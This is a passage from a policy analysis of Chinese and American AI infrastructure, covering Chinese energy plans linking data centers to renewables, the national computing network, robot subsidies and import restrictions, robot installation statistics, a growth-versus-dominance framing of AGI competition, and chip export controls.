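The energy part of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, followed in June. Ma's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) compares it with the previous energy plan, which classed data centers as "new infrastructure" and focused mainly on building them efficiently. The new plan replaces the term "data center" with "computing power" and treats it as an electricity load that planners should connect to clean energy. It also calls for officials to coordinate large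 renewable energy bases with the computing hubs, and for energy-rich regions to attract computing and advanced manufacturing, according to MLex's *China's five-year energy plan backs AI integration, green power for data centers* (2026).

The New Power System Development Plan for 2026 to 2030 extends the same approach to the grid. Under this plan, power lines carry electricity toward demand while computing work moves toward renewable power, according to MLex's *China wants AI, power infrastructure planned together under new grid blueprint* (2026). A utility in PJM's region usually learns about a data center when the developer applies for a connection. Chinese planners hope to choose sites for wind farms, power lines and data centers together, before anyone applies. They cannot do this yet, and at the June briefing an NDRC spokesperson acknowledged remaining obstacles in planning and in how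 prices are set.

### Connecting data centers directly to wind and solar plants

A direct green-power connection is a line from a wind or solar plant to a particular customer. The previous energy plan did not mention such connections. In May 2026, the government began to allow several customers to share one and gave computing facilities priority. Two months later, the State Council, China's cabinet, said that new computing facilities should run mainly on power from non-fossil sources, as National Business Daily reported in *十五五”碳达峰行动方案：加快建设绿色算力设施 鼓励建设零碳算力设施* (2026).

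A data center in Ulanqab gets about 40% of its electricity through a direct connection to its own 300-megawatt wind, solar and battery station. Centrin Data designed the center to use 2.1 terawatt-hours a year, a constant load of about 240 megawatts. The station's capacity is larger than that load, but the wind and sun are often too weak for it to run at full capacity. The company buys more green power on the market and relies on the public grid for the rest. To generate as much electricity as the center uses in a year, the company would need about 750 megawatts of wind and solar, and it would still need the grid at times.

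Centrin also trains AI models around midday, when solar output is highest, and backs up data at night, when the wind is strong. It can shift more than 30% of its load this way.

The effect on costs is less clear. In Zhongwei, the state-owned utility Datang opened a 500-megawatt solar plant in May 2026 and planned a 1.5-gigawatt wind farm for the end of the year. The project is supposed to lower the price of electricity to 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, about 20% below the local average. But an engineer at the Beijing Institute of Technology says that direct connections still cost more per kilowatt-hour than subsidized grid power or an ordinary purchase contract. Investors were far more confident, and Datang's share price more than doubled in a month. The company had to warn them that it had no project combining power and computing in operation.

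### The national computing network

In April 2026, the Communist Party's Politburo made computing one of six infrastructure networks that China should build faster. The others are water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. The computing network would link data centers across the country so that customers could use whichever had spare capacity.

The best-known account of the plan is Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. They said it was at an early stage and details could change. Officials have since announced some figures, which differ from Bloomberg's.

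| | Announced by officials | Reported by Bloomberg's sources |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, 2026 to 2030 | 4 trillion yuan | About 2 trillion yuan; at least 5 trillion with the power grid |
| Source of the money | Mainly companies | Mainly government bonds and state funds |
| Who leads | Market forces play the decisive role | China Mobile and China Telecom run most of the data centers |
| Layout | Eight hubs, ten clusters and three zones for coordinating computing with electricity | Scattered data centers joined into one network by 2028 |
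| Domestic technology | Unconfirmed | At least 80%, including AI chips |

The official investment figure comes from Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026), and the statement about market forces comes from China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). The two totals may be compatible, because Bloomberg's excludes spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. According to Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), officials had already given the figure of 2 trillion yuan in January 2025, as the total investment they expected in data infrastructure over five years. The 80% quota for domestic technology would matter most in a contest with the United States, but it has the least support from official sources.

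Four trillion yuan over five years is about $118 billion a year. Bloomberg put the leading American companies' planned spending for 2026 at $725 billion, about six times as much. Building costs less in China, so the gap in what the money buys is somewhat smaller.

China had 2,185 exaflops of computing capacity for AI in June 2026 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that this was 177% more than a year earlier. People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026) reports that an official plan from August sets a target of 9,800 exaflops by 2030. To reach it, capacity would have to grow by about 40% a year, much more slowly than it has been growing.

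### Qingyang

Qingyang, a city on the Loess Plateau in Gansu, is one of the ten clusters. *When power meets computing*, by the Jiemian News reporters Tian and Jiang, reports that the city had 11 data centers in the spring of 2026, with more than 140 exaflops of capacity, about 7% of the national total. The operators include China Telecom, Kingsoft Cloud, Chindata and the state-owned China Energy Engineering Group. Some of the data centers use large clusters of Chinese-made chips.

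A project under construction in July would add 108 exaflops of computing capacity and has room for over 8,800 high-density racks, according to *十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026), a feature by the state news agency Xinhua. In November, state television showed a new center in Qingyang that was about to open fully, with more than 12,000 standard racks. The broadcast, *算力网加速织就 助力数字中国建设* (2026), said the center would train and run AI models. The center is expected to cut the time needed to update the models that drive cars from months to hours.

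A Beijing company sells overseas clients access to AI models that run in Qingyang, Gansu, so a designer in another country who edits a photo with AI may be using electricity from that province.

The electricity comes largely from wind and solar power. Tian and Jiang give a generating cost of around 0.1 yuan per kilowatt-hour (a little over 1 US cent) in some western regions, but customers pay more because they also cover transmission, storage and backup. The green power price of around 0.35 yuan in Inner Mongolia and the planned price of 0.36 yuan in Zhongwei are better estimates of what a western data center might pay.

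The article also presents cheap power as one reason that Chinese models are cheap to use. It compares DeepSeek's price of $0.42 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) with about $15 for comparable models. Electricity can explain only a little of this 36-fold difference. If it makes up half of a data center's operating costs, as brokerage estimates in the article suggest, free electricity would only halve those costs. Most of the difference must come from the models themselves and from what each company chooses to charge.

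Qingyang also has problems with its power supply. Many of the wind and solar farms are more than 100 kilometers from the data centers, so developers have to build long power lines. When a farm produces more than its data center can use, the owner sometimes cannot sell the surplus to anyone else. That makes it expensive to build enough wind and solar to cover calm or cloudy days. Power companies are also unsure how much computing the city will need.

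### Idle data centers and crowded grids

The official utilization rate of China's computing facilities was 71.4% in June 2026, according to People's Daily. Because this is an average, a lot of equipment could still be mostly idle. If a quarter of the country's capacity ran at 15% and the rest at 90%, the average would be about 71%.

Other accounts suggest a similar divide. Zhao and colleagues report that some data centers reach 80% utilization immediately, while others stay at 10% to 20% for years. Yue Hao, a senior engineer at a power company in northern Hebei, says data centers in the northwest reach only 30% of their planned electricity load by their fifth year. His measure differs from the official one, because a low figure may reflect a developer's request for too large a connection. Either way, the grid company has built lines and substations for demand that never arrived. FERC required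 financial guarantees from developers in PJM's region because of the equivalent risk there.

Local planning is part of the cause, because regions built their own computing centers with different equipment and standards, which left many isolated from one another. The national network is supposed to fix this by sending work to idle machines. A manager at a supercomputing site in Zhengzhou says this kind of scheduling raised utilization across the network from under 50% to full. His company sells the service, so the claim needs independent support, but the method could plausibly help. By July, a national platform was monitoring about 70% of China's AI computing capacity. It can move a job only if the data is cheap to send and the software runs on the receiving center's chips.

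China has surplus electricity nationally, but in some places a shortage of substation capacity can hold back data centers. In Datong, once known as China's coal capital, computing used more than 6 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 40% more than the year before, overtaking the coal industry. It now accounts for 26% of the local grid's load. A large data center takes 8 to 24 months to build, but a substation takes three to five years to plan, approve and build. The United States has a similar problem, although China has more power available once the connection is ready.

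### Secure, green and cheap power

Yue calls the underlying conflict an "impossible triangle". Data center operators want electricity that is reliable, clean and cheap, but improving one of these usually makes another worse. Wind and solar power are cheap and clean but unreliable. Batteries and backup plants make the supply reliable but raise its cost, and coal is reliable but not clean.

Reliability matters to operators because a voltage dip lasting a millisecond can corrupt a training run. Yue cites an Amazon estimate that one minute of interruption costs $5 million. AI data centers can also make the grid less stable. In northern Hebei, renewables account for more than 81% of generating capacity, so supply can swing sharply as well as demand. Chinese regulators are aware of an accident in northern Virginia in July 2024, when a small voltage disturbance caused about 60 data centers to switch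 to backup power at once, removing some 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid within seconds.

Under the May action plan, data centers could choose between delaying work to get cheaper, greener power and paying more for a steady supply. This requires prices that change with the state of the grid, but China's government set electricity prices for most of the industry's history. Local rules on how to reward flexible customers are still missing. Yue says the income from adjusting demand rarely covers the risk to the computing, so most projects are still experiments.

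The experiments are small. In Shanghai in December 2025, the grid company and China Telecom moved work from 104 AI chips to a site in Fujian province within three minutes. This reduced the load in Shanghai by 50 kilowatts, while a one-gigawatt data center draws 20,000 times as much. Inside the large technology companies, energy managers often have no authority to move computing work, and the staff with that authority see little reason to risk an interruption for small savings.

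### Surplus power, stimulus or a bid for dominance

Bloomberg described the network as serving China's ambition to surpass the United States in AI. Chinese sources also mention competition. Caixin's article ends by calling the coordination of power and computing a requirement for winning the global AI race. Guo Liang, an engineer at a government research academy, told People's Daily that planners considered industrial development, technological competition and security when setting the 2030 targets. Competition is clearly one of the motives, but a country can want to win an AI race without expecting lasting dominance over other countries.

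Surplus renewable power explains the locations better. Ma finds that the largest computing clusters are in the regions that waste the most wind and solar power, and concludes that the government wants data centers to absorb the surplus. He adds that a backlash abroad against China's solar panel exports gives Beijing a reason to find more uses for the panels at home. Yet data centers still use too little power to solve the problem. Chinese wind and solar output rose by about 465 terawatt-hours in 2025, more than twice what all its data centers used.

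The government also wants to support the economy. Fixed investment in China fell by 3.8% in 2025, and investment in real estate development fell by 17.2%. Xinhua presents the six networks as a way to expand domestic demand and stabilize growth. Officials expect about 5 trillion yuan of investment in underground pipes by 2030, a trillion more than in computing. The inclusion of both in the same program is some evidence that the government does not expect computing to decide the balance of power.

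Regional development and self-reliance explain much of the rest. The hubs bring investment to poorer inland provinces, and state television's examples of their benefits include an AI system in Inner Mongolia that recognizes individual cows by their faces. A quota for domestic technology, if the government adopts one, would protect China from American export controls, but it would also mean using weaker chips for some years. Fear of being cut off is enough to explain that sacrifice, even if China has no plan for dominance.

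The program fits the growth view much better than the single-system view. China is spreading computing across many regions and industries, and the network's marketplace already has more than 10,000 business customers. It also sells computing to foreigners, which a government worried about diffusion would limit. The main evidence for the single-system view is the plan for clusters of more than 100,000 chips, large enough to train frontier models. But such clusters would also be useful for ordinary commercial models, and the plan doesn't reserve them for one laboratory or set a deadline for a particular model.

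Under the growth view, electricity would matter whatever China's motive for expanding it. In Binder's model of a fully automated economy, energy is the industry that takes longest to reproduce itself. China expanded its generating capacity by 16% in 2025, but a shortage of advanced chips currently limits how much of its electricity it can use for AI.

If data centers outgrow the surplus, the government's response will be a better test of its motive. Researchers at State Grid, the main grid company, estimate that if data centers use 800 terawatt-hours in 2030, China will need another 120 gigawatts of reliable capacity, costing more than 2 trillion yuan. Absorbing wasted wind and solar power would not justify that expense. If the government pays for the capacity anyway, well before customers have committed to use it, the case that China is building power for the sake of AI will be much stronger.

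## Subsidies for robots and factories in China and the United States

Electricity and chips for AI help a country design things, but making them still takes people and machines. Suppose engineering and management account for a fifth of the cost of a power transformer. If AI did that work for free, the transformer would still cost four-fifths as much, and the factory would still need the same number of people to wind the copper. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said physical embodiment and infrastructure would be the main bottleneck once AGI exists.

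Robots could ease the shortage of physical labor, so a government's support for robots is better evidence of the growth view than its support for data centers.

### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

China's State Council set out the AI Plus program in opinions issued in August 2025, about a year and a half after the government's annual work report first outlined the idea. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026), a brief from the National University of Singapore, lists the program's targets: more than 70% penetration of AI devices and agents by 2027, more than 90% by 2030, and comprehensive modernization through AI by 2035.

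These targets measure how many people and firms use AI, not how much more they produce. A phone with an AI assistant probably counts toward the 90%, so China could reach the target without making any more electrical transformers. But the program also covers factories. Chinese manufacturers already use AI to inspect products, listen for faults in machinery and schedule work, and Kong and Li consider such applications the strongest part of China's AI industry. They also connect the program to the need to raise productivity as growth slows.

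The 15th Five-Year Plan goes further on robots. In October 2025, the Communist Party's recommendations for the plan listed embodied AI (AI that controls a body, such as a robot) as a frontier industry alongside quantum computing, brain-computer interfaces and 6G. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), the finished plan makes robotics central to the industrial system and treats robots as main drivers of economic growth. Takayuki Ito, then the federation's president, pointed out that thousands of regional and sectoral plans now have to follow it.

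This is close to the policy that the growth view implies, and the single-system view implies little about it. But China's robot strategy began ten years ago, long before anyone in government had reason to plan around AGI. Its stated aims include becoming technologically self-reliant and modernizing older industries. China's workforce is also shrinking, which would be reason enough to buy robots.

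### Chinese subsidies and the humanoid crowd

Much of the support comes through investment funds and city governments. In March 2025, China's National Development and Reform Commission announced a state-backed venture capital fund that it expected to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for AI and other advanced technologies. That is about $7 billion a year, or 1% of what the leading American technology companies planned to spend in 2026.

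Chinese cities add their own subsidies. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Shenzhen had set up a 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics, and that Wuhan was offering suppliers of humanoid robots up to 5 million yuan and free office space. Cities have also backed sites where people guide robots through chores such as folding T-shirts, to produce data the robots learn from.

By November 2025, the NDRC was worried about the result. Its spokesperson said that China had more than 150 companies making humanoid robots, over half of them startups or newcomers from other industries, and warned that near-identical products could flood the market and crowd out research. The research firm Omdia estimated that humanoid makers worldwide shipped about 13,000 robots that year. Three Chinese companies, AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech, shipped about 10,000 of them. Even if Chinese companies had made all the rest,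 the other 147 or so would have shipped an average of about 20 each.

Having many small companies is wasteful, but China built its electric car and solar panel industries this way. Most of the entrants failed or will fail, and the survivors are very good at making the product cheaply. A planner who held the growth view might accept the waste to get those survivors. The NDRC's warning suggests that Chinese officials are less willing to accept it.

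### American money for chips and magnets

The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a short section on manufacturing, which recommends federal investment in new manufacturing technologies and a meeting of companies and officials to identify supply-chain problems in making robots and drones. The government's web page for the plan, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, says that whoever has the "largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap economic and security benefits. The emphasis on size fits the growth view, but the largest ecosystem could be one of software companies rather than factories.

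In the United States, the large subsidies have gone to chips. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for semiconductor factories, along with a 25% tax credit that Congress raised to 35% in July 2025. A month later, the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it from grants that Intel had not yet received. Congress passed the CHIPS Act largely because so many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and it did so before OpenAI released ChatGPT. People with either view of AI would favor building chip factories.

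A smaller deal is more directly relevant to robots. In July 2025, the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a company that mines rare earths in California and makes magnets from them, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Strong magnets go into the motors of robots, electric cars and missiles. China had restricted exports of several rare earths and magnets that April, and the department needed them for weapons, which was reason enough to make the deal regardless of AI.

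### American limits on imported robots

In 2026, the main American measures aimed specifically at robots were import restrictions. On July 28, the Federal Communications Commission added two kinds of foreign-made equipment to its Covered List: mobile robots, such as humanoids and four-legged robots, and connected power inverters, which convert the output of solar panels and batteries into the form the grid uses (FCC fact sheet, 2026). New models of equipment on the list cannot get the approval that most electronics need before they can be sold in the United States.

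The restriction has large exceptions for models that the commission had already approved, purchases by the federal government, and robots that the Defense Department clears as safe. Ordinary robot arms bolted to a factory floor are also exempt because they are not mobile robots. The rule applies to every foreign country, including allies, although Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that observers widely understand China to be the target. Six days earlier, the House of Representatives had passed a defense bill that would bar the Pentagon from buying certain humanoids. Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) describes that ban as aimed at foreign adversaries.

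Security officials worried that a foreign power could take control of the robots remotely or use them to spy on Americans. The danger is plausible because the robots are networked, carry cameras and move around. But restricting inverters makes it harder to add solar power and batteries, at least until other suppliers expand, and a government determined to outgrow China would want both.

On October 28, Trump turned to fixed robots and accepted a Commerce Department finding that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, but he imposed no tariffs. According to *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (Stan, 2026), Trump ordered trade talks and an update within 180 days, by late April 2027. After that he could impose tariffs or quotas, or set up a program to encourage investment in American production. The proclamation's reasons are mainly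 military. The country needs these machines to build aircraft, tanks, ships and munitions, and American companies do not make enough of them.

The investigation covers robots as well as computer-controlled machining centers, grinding machines, stamping presses, industrial furnaces and laser cutters, according to Phoenix's *特朗普认定进口威胁国家安全* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng.com. Critics warned that tariffs on these machines, which are used to make other machines, would raise the cost of the factories Trump wants. The delay also pushed any tariffs past the November elections, in which voters' main concern was the cost of living.

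*美國評估進口機器人威脅國安* (Yam News, Taiwan, 2026) reports that robots and industrial machinery were used to make about $7.1 trillion of finished goods in 2024. The output of the equipment itself was about $86 billion, little more than 1% of the production that depends on it. Critics worry because a tariff that helped equipment makers by raising prices could easily cost their customers more than the makers gained.

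In April 2026, Trump set a temporarily reduced tariff of 15% on fixed industrial machinery and power equipment made largely of steel, aluminum or copper, according to the White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*. The rate for similar metal-heavy products was 25%. The lower rate suggests that officials recognized that the tariff would raise costs for factories and power plants, though they still imposed it.

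One argument for these barriers fits the growth view. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told executives in a closed meeting that his department was scrutinizing subsidized Chinese robots. TechNews's *機器人成美中科技新戰場* (2026), relaying a Politico report, explains the fear that such robots will take the market before American manufacturers are big enough to compete. Protection can give a young industry time to grow, but it works better when the government also supports the industry. In October 2026, a vice president of Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker, was still treating an import ruling as a sign that such support was coming.

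### How many robots each country installs

An industrial robot is typically a programmable arm that welds, paints or moves parts, often behind a safety fence. The table shows installations in 2025 from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The last column shows installations divided by population.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Per million people |
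|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 250 |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 110 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 290 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 580 |
| Germany | Just under 25,000 | −8% | 300 |
| India | 10,500 | +15% | 7 |

China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots, nine times as many as the United States. It installed nearly 60,000 more than in the previous year, an increase one and a half times the American total.

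China also has the most factory robots, with 2,027,000 in 2024 according to China Daily (2025), about 4.5 times as many as Japan, which was second. Adding the 2025 installations gives at most 2.38 million of the 5 million worldwide, since factories may have scrapped some.

The robots went mostly to established industries. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics companies installed 96,400, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery companies 78,700. Installations grew fastest in the last group, by 44%. This matters for the growth view because that group includes companies that make machines for other industries.

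None of this resembles an industrial explosion yet. The world's stock of robots grew by 9% in 2025. At that pace it would double in eight years, compared with one year in Forethought's essay on the industrial explosion. The federation forecasts that the Chinese market will grow by 5% to 10% a year through 2029. These forecasts presumably assume that AGI does not arrive, so they cannot be used to predict growth if it does.

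Investors have so far put much less money into AI's physical work than into its mental work. The world market for industrial robot installations reached a record $16.7 billion, according to Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026*. The leading American technology companies planned to spend more than 40 times that amount in 2026. Robot prices exclude the engineering and other equipment around each robot, but even if these tripled the total, the companies' planned spending would still be more than 13 times as large.

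### What humanoids can do in factories

A general-purpose robot should be able to switch from one job to another without a new machine or a redesigned production line. Humanoids are the best-known attempt, because factories already suit the human body. Companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025, equal to about 2% of that year's industrial robots, and many went to universities and laboratories. Those put to work are mostly in confined industrial spaces such as car factories and warehouses, according to AFP's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026).

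Humanoid robots in factories have done simple jobs. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, loading more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding, or about 72 an hour. An ordinary robot arm could probably also have learned this one task. A UBTech executive estimated in early 2026 that the company's humanoids were 30% to 50% as productive as people at jobs such as stacking boxes and checking quality.

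Robots can be useful even if they work more slowly than people. A robot that works at 40% of human speed for 20 hours a day gets as much done as a person in an eight-hour shift. Reliability, price and the range of tasks are harder problems, though AI could quickly improve reliability and range. Figures from a year ago may understate what the newest machines can do. Still, the physical expansion that Davidson describes needs robots that can install, repair and rebuild other machines, which is much harder than loading parts.

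### Magnets, gears and motors

China's position is strongest in magnets. According to the IEA, China accounted for 94% of the world's sintered permanent magnets, the type used in robot motors, in 2024. Robots also need reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Japan leads in reducers, and the Japanese company Nabtesco says it makes about 60% of the precision reducers used in the joints of medium and large industrial robots.

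The American gap is wider. Robert Little, a former robotics strategist at the manufacturer Novanta, told the trade press that he worried most about domestic supplies of sensors, precision gears and actuators, the motor units that move a robot's joints. Teradyne Robotics and the Japanese companies FANUC and Yaskawa are expanding production in the United States. But assembling robots there does not help much in a crisis if the gears and magnets come from overseas.

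Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for one of Tesla's humanoid robots would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. Forethought's essay calculated that a humanoid might pay for itself in about five months, before allowing for bottlenecks. If the robot's price rose in proportion to the cost of its parts, this would take about 14 months. An American government that wanted to increase the number of robots quickly would have to either depend on Chinese suppliers or pay much more for parts.

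China also depends on foreign robot suppliers, though less. They provided 45% of the robots that Chinese factories installed in 2025, slightly more than the year before. Some of them have factories in China, so the figure overstates how many robots China could lose if its trading partners cut it off.

### Losing the race to AGI and winning the industrial one

On Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states would have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, so that such a state could lose the race to AGI and still dominate industry.

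A state that gets AGI later could still overtake the first if its industry grows faster. In a simple example, a democracy and an authoritarian state start with industries of equal size. The democracy gets AGI first, and its industry begins to double every 18 months. The authoritarian state gets AGI two years later, but its industry doubles every 12 months. Six years after the democracy gets AGI, both industries are 16 times their original size, and the authoritarian state is ahead from then on. If its industry had started twice as large, it would have caught up after three years instead of six. That larger starting size is plausible for China, given its lead in electricity.

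Davidson and MacAskill suggest that a country with twice its rival's GDP could have the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. Economies have been doubling about every 30 years, which may be where the figure comes from. A larger economy alone clearly does not give a country this lead today. The American economy is eight times the size of Britain's, or three doublings, but British weapons are not 90 years behind American ones. Britain can buy or copy what Americans invent, so a country would have to keep its technology to itself to gain the 30-year lead.

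The argument holds only if authoritarian states can build faster than democracies. China's power plants are good evidence that they can, and Chinese officials do not have to win referendums on data centers. Robots are less convincing evidence. South Korea, a democracy, installs more than twice as many per person as China, and Germany and Japan also install more per person than China. India is a democracy too and has hardly any robots. South Korea, Germany and Japan all have large car or electronics industries, which seem to matter more than the form of government.

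It is also unclear how much speed a government gains by ignoring rules. In Forethought's interview about his work, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), Binder says that his estimate of yearly doubling holds even under heavy regulation. If he is right, democracies could keep many of their rules and still grow explosively. A reader's comment on the forum version of the interview objects that Binder's analysis shows such growth is possible but barely addresses how likely it is.

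An authoritarian state might instead gain by investing more. China invests around 40% of its GDP and the United States a little over 20%, partly because Chinese households receive and spend a smaller share of their country's income. When machines make machines, any output that people consume cannot go into the next factory. A government that can hold down consumption for years therefore has an advantage, which is probably the strongest reason to take the argument seriously.

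Investment helps only if it produces something useful. If a third of the authoritarian state's new machinery in the example stood idle, its industry would double every 18 months instead of every 12. That is the same pace as the democracy's, so the authoritarian state would never catch up. Waste on that scale is easy to find in China, for example in its underused data centers and among humanoid robot companies with almost no sales.

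The market for ordinary industrial robots looks healthier. Installations by foreign suppliers rose by 27% in 2025 and those by Chinese suppliers by 15%. If subsidies for local manufacturers had been driving the market, Chinese suppliers would probably have grown faster. Chinese factories seem to be buying robots because they have work for them. Waste may therefore be worst in new industries that officials have singled out, which would include humanoid robots in an industrial explosion.

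Better AI could reduce the waste through better planning, though it might not eliminate it. A commenter on Forethought's episode argues that a very capable AI could work out what it takes to make a chair, which today's planners learn from prices, but that it would be much harder for the AI to work out how badly a particular person wants the chair. Markets collect that information through buying and selling, and a state that overrides them loses some of it.

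Weak demand is also a problem for China today. Its factories make more than its households buy, so they depend on foreign customers, and foreign governments increasingly object. AFP's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States proposed tariffs on China, the European Union and other partners over alleged excess manufacturing capacity. Weak demand would matter less during an industrial explosion, because other factories would be the main buyers of new machines and a state could place the orders itself. Until then, a robot maker without customers needs subsidies to survive.

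The authoritarian state must also get AGI before the leader is too far ahead to catch. With a delay of four years instead of two, it would need 12 years to catch up, by which time both industries would be 256 times their original size. They would probably have run into limits on energy or materials well before that. Besides the design for an AGI, a country also needs a great many advanced chips to run it in every factory, and China finds those chips the hardest part to get.

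## Chip export controls and data centers in the Gulf

China has plenty of electricity for AI but too few advanced chips to use it, while the United States has most of the world's advanced chips but has trouble connecting them to the grid. American officials use export controls to prolong China's chip shortage. American companies have begun to look abroad for power, and some have gone to the Persian Gulf with the U.S. government's support.

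### Where the AI chips are

*Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Researchers usually measure computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, and Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) estimates the world total at 17.1 million. Those shares would give the United States about 12.3 million and China about 1.7 million. The total has more than tripled every year, so the counts go out of date much faster than the shares.

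Epoch AI gets a similar figure for China by a different method. It estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of the country's computing power, which implies a total of about two million. Some of the evidence comes from trade statistics, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

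Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and the smuggling estimate leaves these chips out. The United States and China therefore differ less in how many chips they can use than in how many are inside their borders.

China can't close the gap soon with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei can use. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory makers to narrow this to 11 times by 2028, but by then Nvidia will get about nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei does, up from nearly three. Together, these differences would put Huawei's output at around 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times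 its domestic supply of memory that year, it would reach only about 11%. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, which raises the national total somewhat.

### The cost of running less efficient chips

Huawei's chips also need more electricity for the same work. The company's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100 equivalents running on 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts each, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The global average is about 0.67 kilowatts, based on the 15 million H100 equivalents and just over 10 gigawatts reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The table shows the cost of this difference for 100,000 H100 equivalents running all year at 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the planned price of green power in Zhongwei.

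| | World average | Huawei at Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 67 MW | 210 MW |
| Electricity in a year | 0.58 TWh | 1.84 TWh |
| Cost in a year | 210 million yuan ($31 million) | 660 million yuan ($98 million) |

Huawei's chips use about three times as much electricity as the world average for the same computing power. For 100,000 H100 equivalents, the extra electricity costs $67 million a year before cooling, which is small compared with the price of the equipment. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, which implies about $7.9 billion for 100,000 H100 equivalents, or $1.6 billion a year if they last five years. The extra electricity adds about 4% to that. The world average includes many older chips, so Huawei would compare worse with Nvidia's newest, but the extra electricity would still cost little compared with the equipment.

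China could also supply the power on a much larger scale. If it had as much computing power as the United States, all of it as inefficient as Horinger, the chips would draw about 26 gigawatts and use some 226 terawatt-hours a year. That is less than half the growth in Chinese electricity generation in 2025. China's AI industry is severely short of chips, and cheap electricity does little to make up for the shortage.

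### Whether power really limits the United States

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington research organization CSIS, treats electricity as the main American weakness in AI. The industry seems to agree. In a Deloitte survey cited by Fortune (2025), grid stress was the clear limiting factor for new data centers.

Others think the problem is smaller, or at least different. The magazine Works in Progress argues that the country has enough energy and that the difficulty is connecting so many new data centers to it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* discusses the Duke study, whose lower estimate is that the grid could take 76 gigawatts of flexible new load. That is well above the minimum of 50 gigawatts that Anthropic expected American AI to need by 2028.

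Researchers at Epoch AI argue that electricity is such a small part of the cost of AI that developers can pay for sources other customers would find too expensive. A one-gigawatt data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, or $10 billion to $12 billion a year over five years. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run it at full capacity costs about $700 million a year. Paying twice as much for power from gas turbines, or from solar panels and batteries, would raise the developer's yearly costs by 6% or 7%, an increase most developers would accept to open a year earlier.

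The record so far supports the optimists. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2, is in Tennessee and has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger. But paying more doesn't create more gas turbines, and a developer who outbids a utility for one only shifts the shortage to someone else. This matters more on the growth view than on the single-system view. A company training a frontier model can pay double for electricity, but an aluminum smelter can't, and neither can most of the factories that an industrial explosion would need. Power may therefore be a serious obstacle to American industry even if it is only a minor one for American AI.

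### Tightening and loosening, 2024 to 2026

The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened these controls in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Among other things, the rule restricted high-bandwidth memory, which is now Huawei's worst shortage.

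A month later, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. According to the law firm King & Spalding, exporters would have needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for 18 allies and partners and for approved data-center operators. The rule also covered the weights of some of the most advanced closed models. Of the American export controls of the period, it best fits the single-system view.

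In May 2025, four months after Biden left office, Trump officials said they would leave the AI Diffusion Rule unenforced. That left exporters unsure which restrictions still applied, and Chinese companies may have used the confusion to buy Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, Quartz (2026) reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) responded a year later, in guidance dated May 31, 2026, which stated that companies with Chinese parent companies needed licenses wherever they were located, and that this requirement predated the rule.

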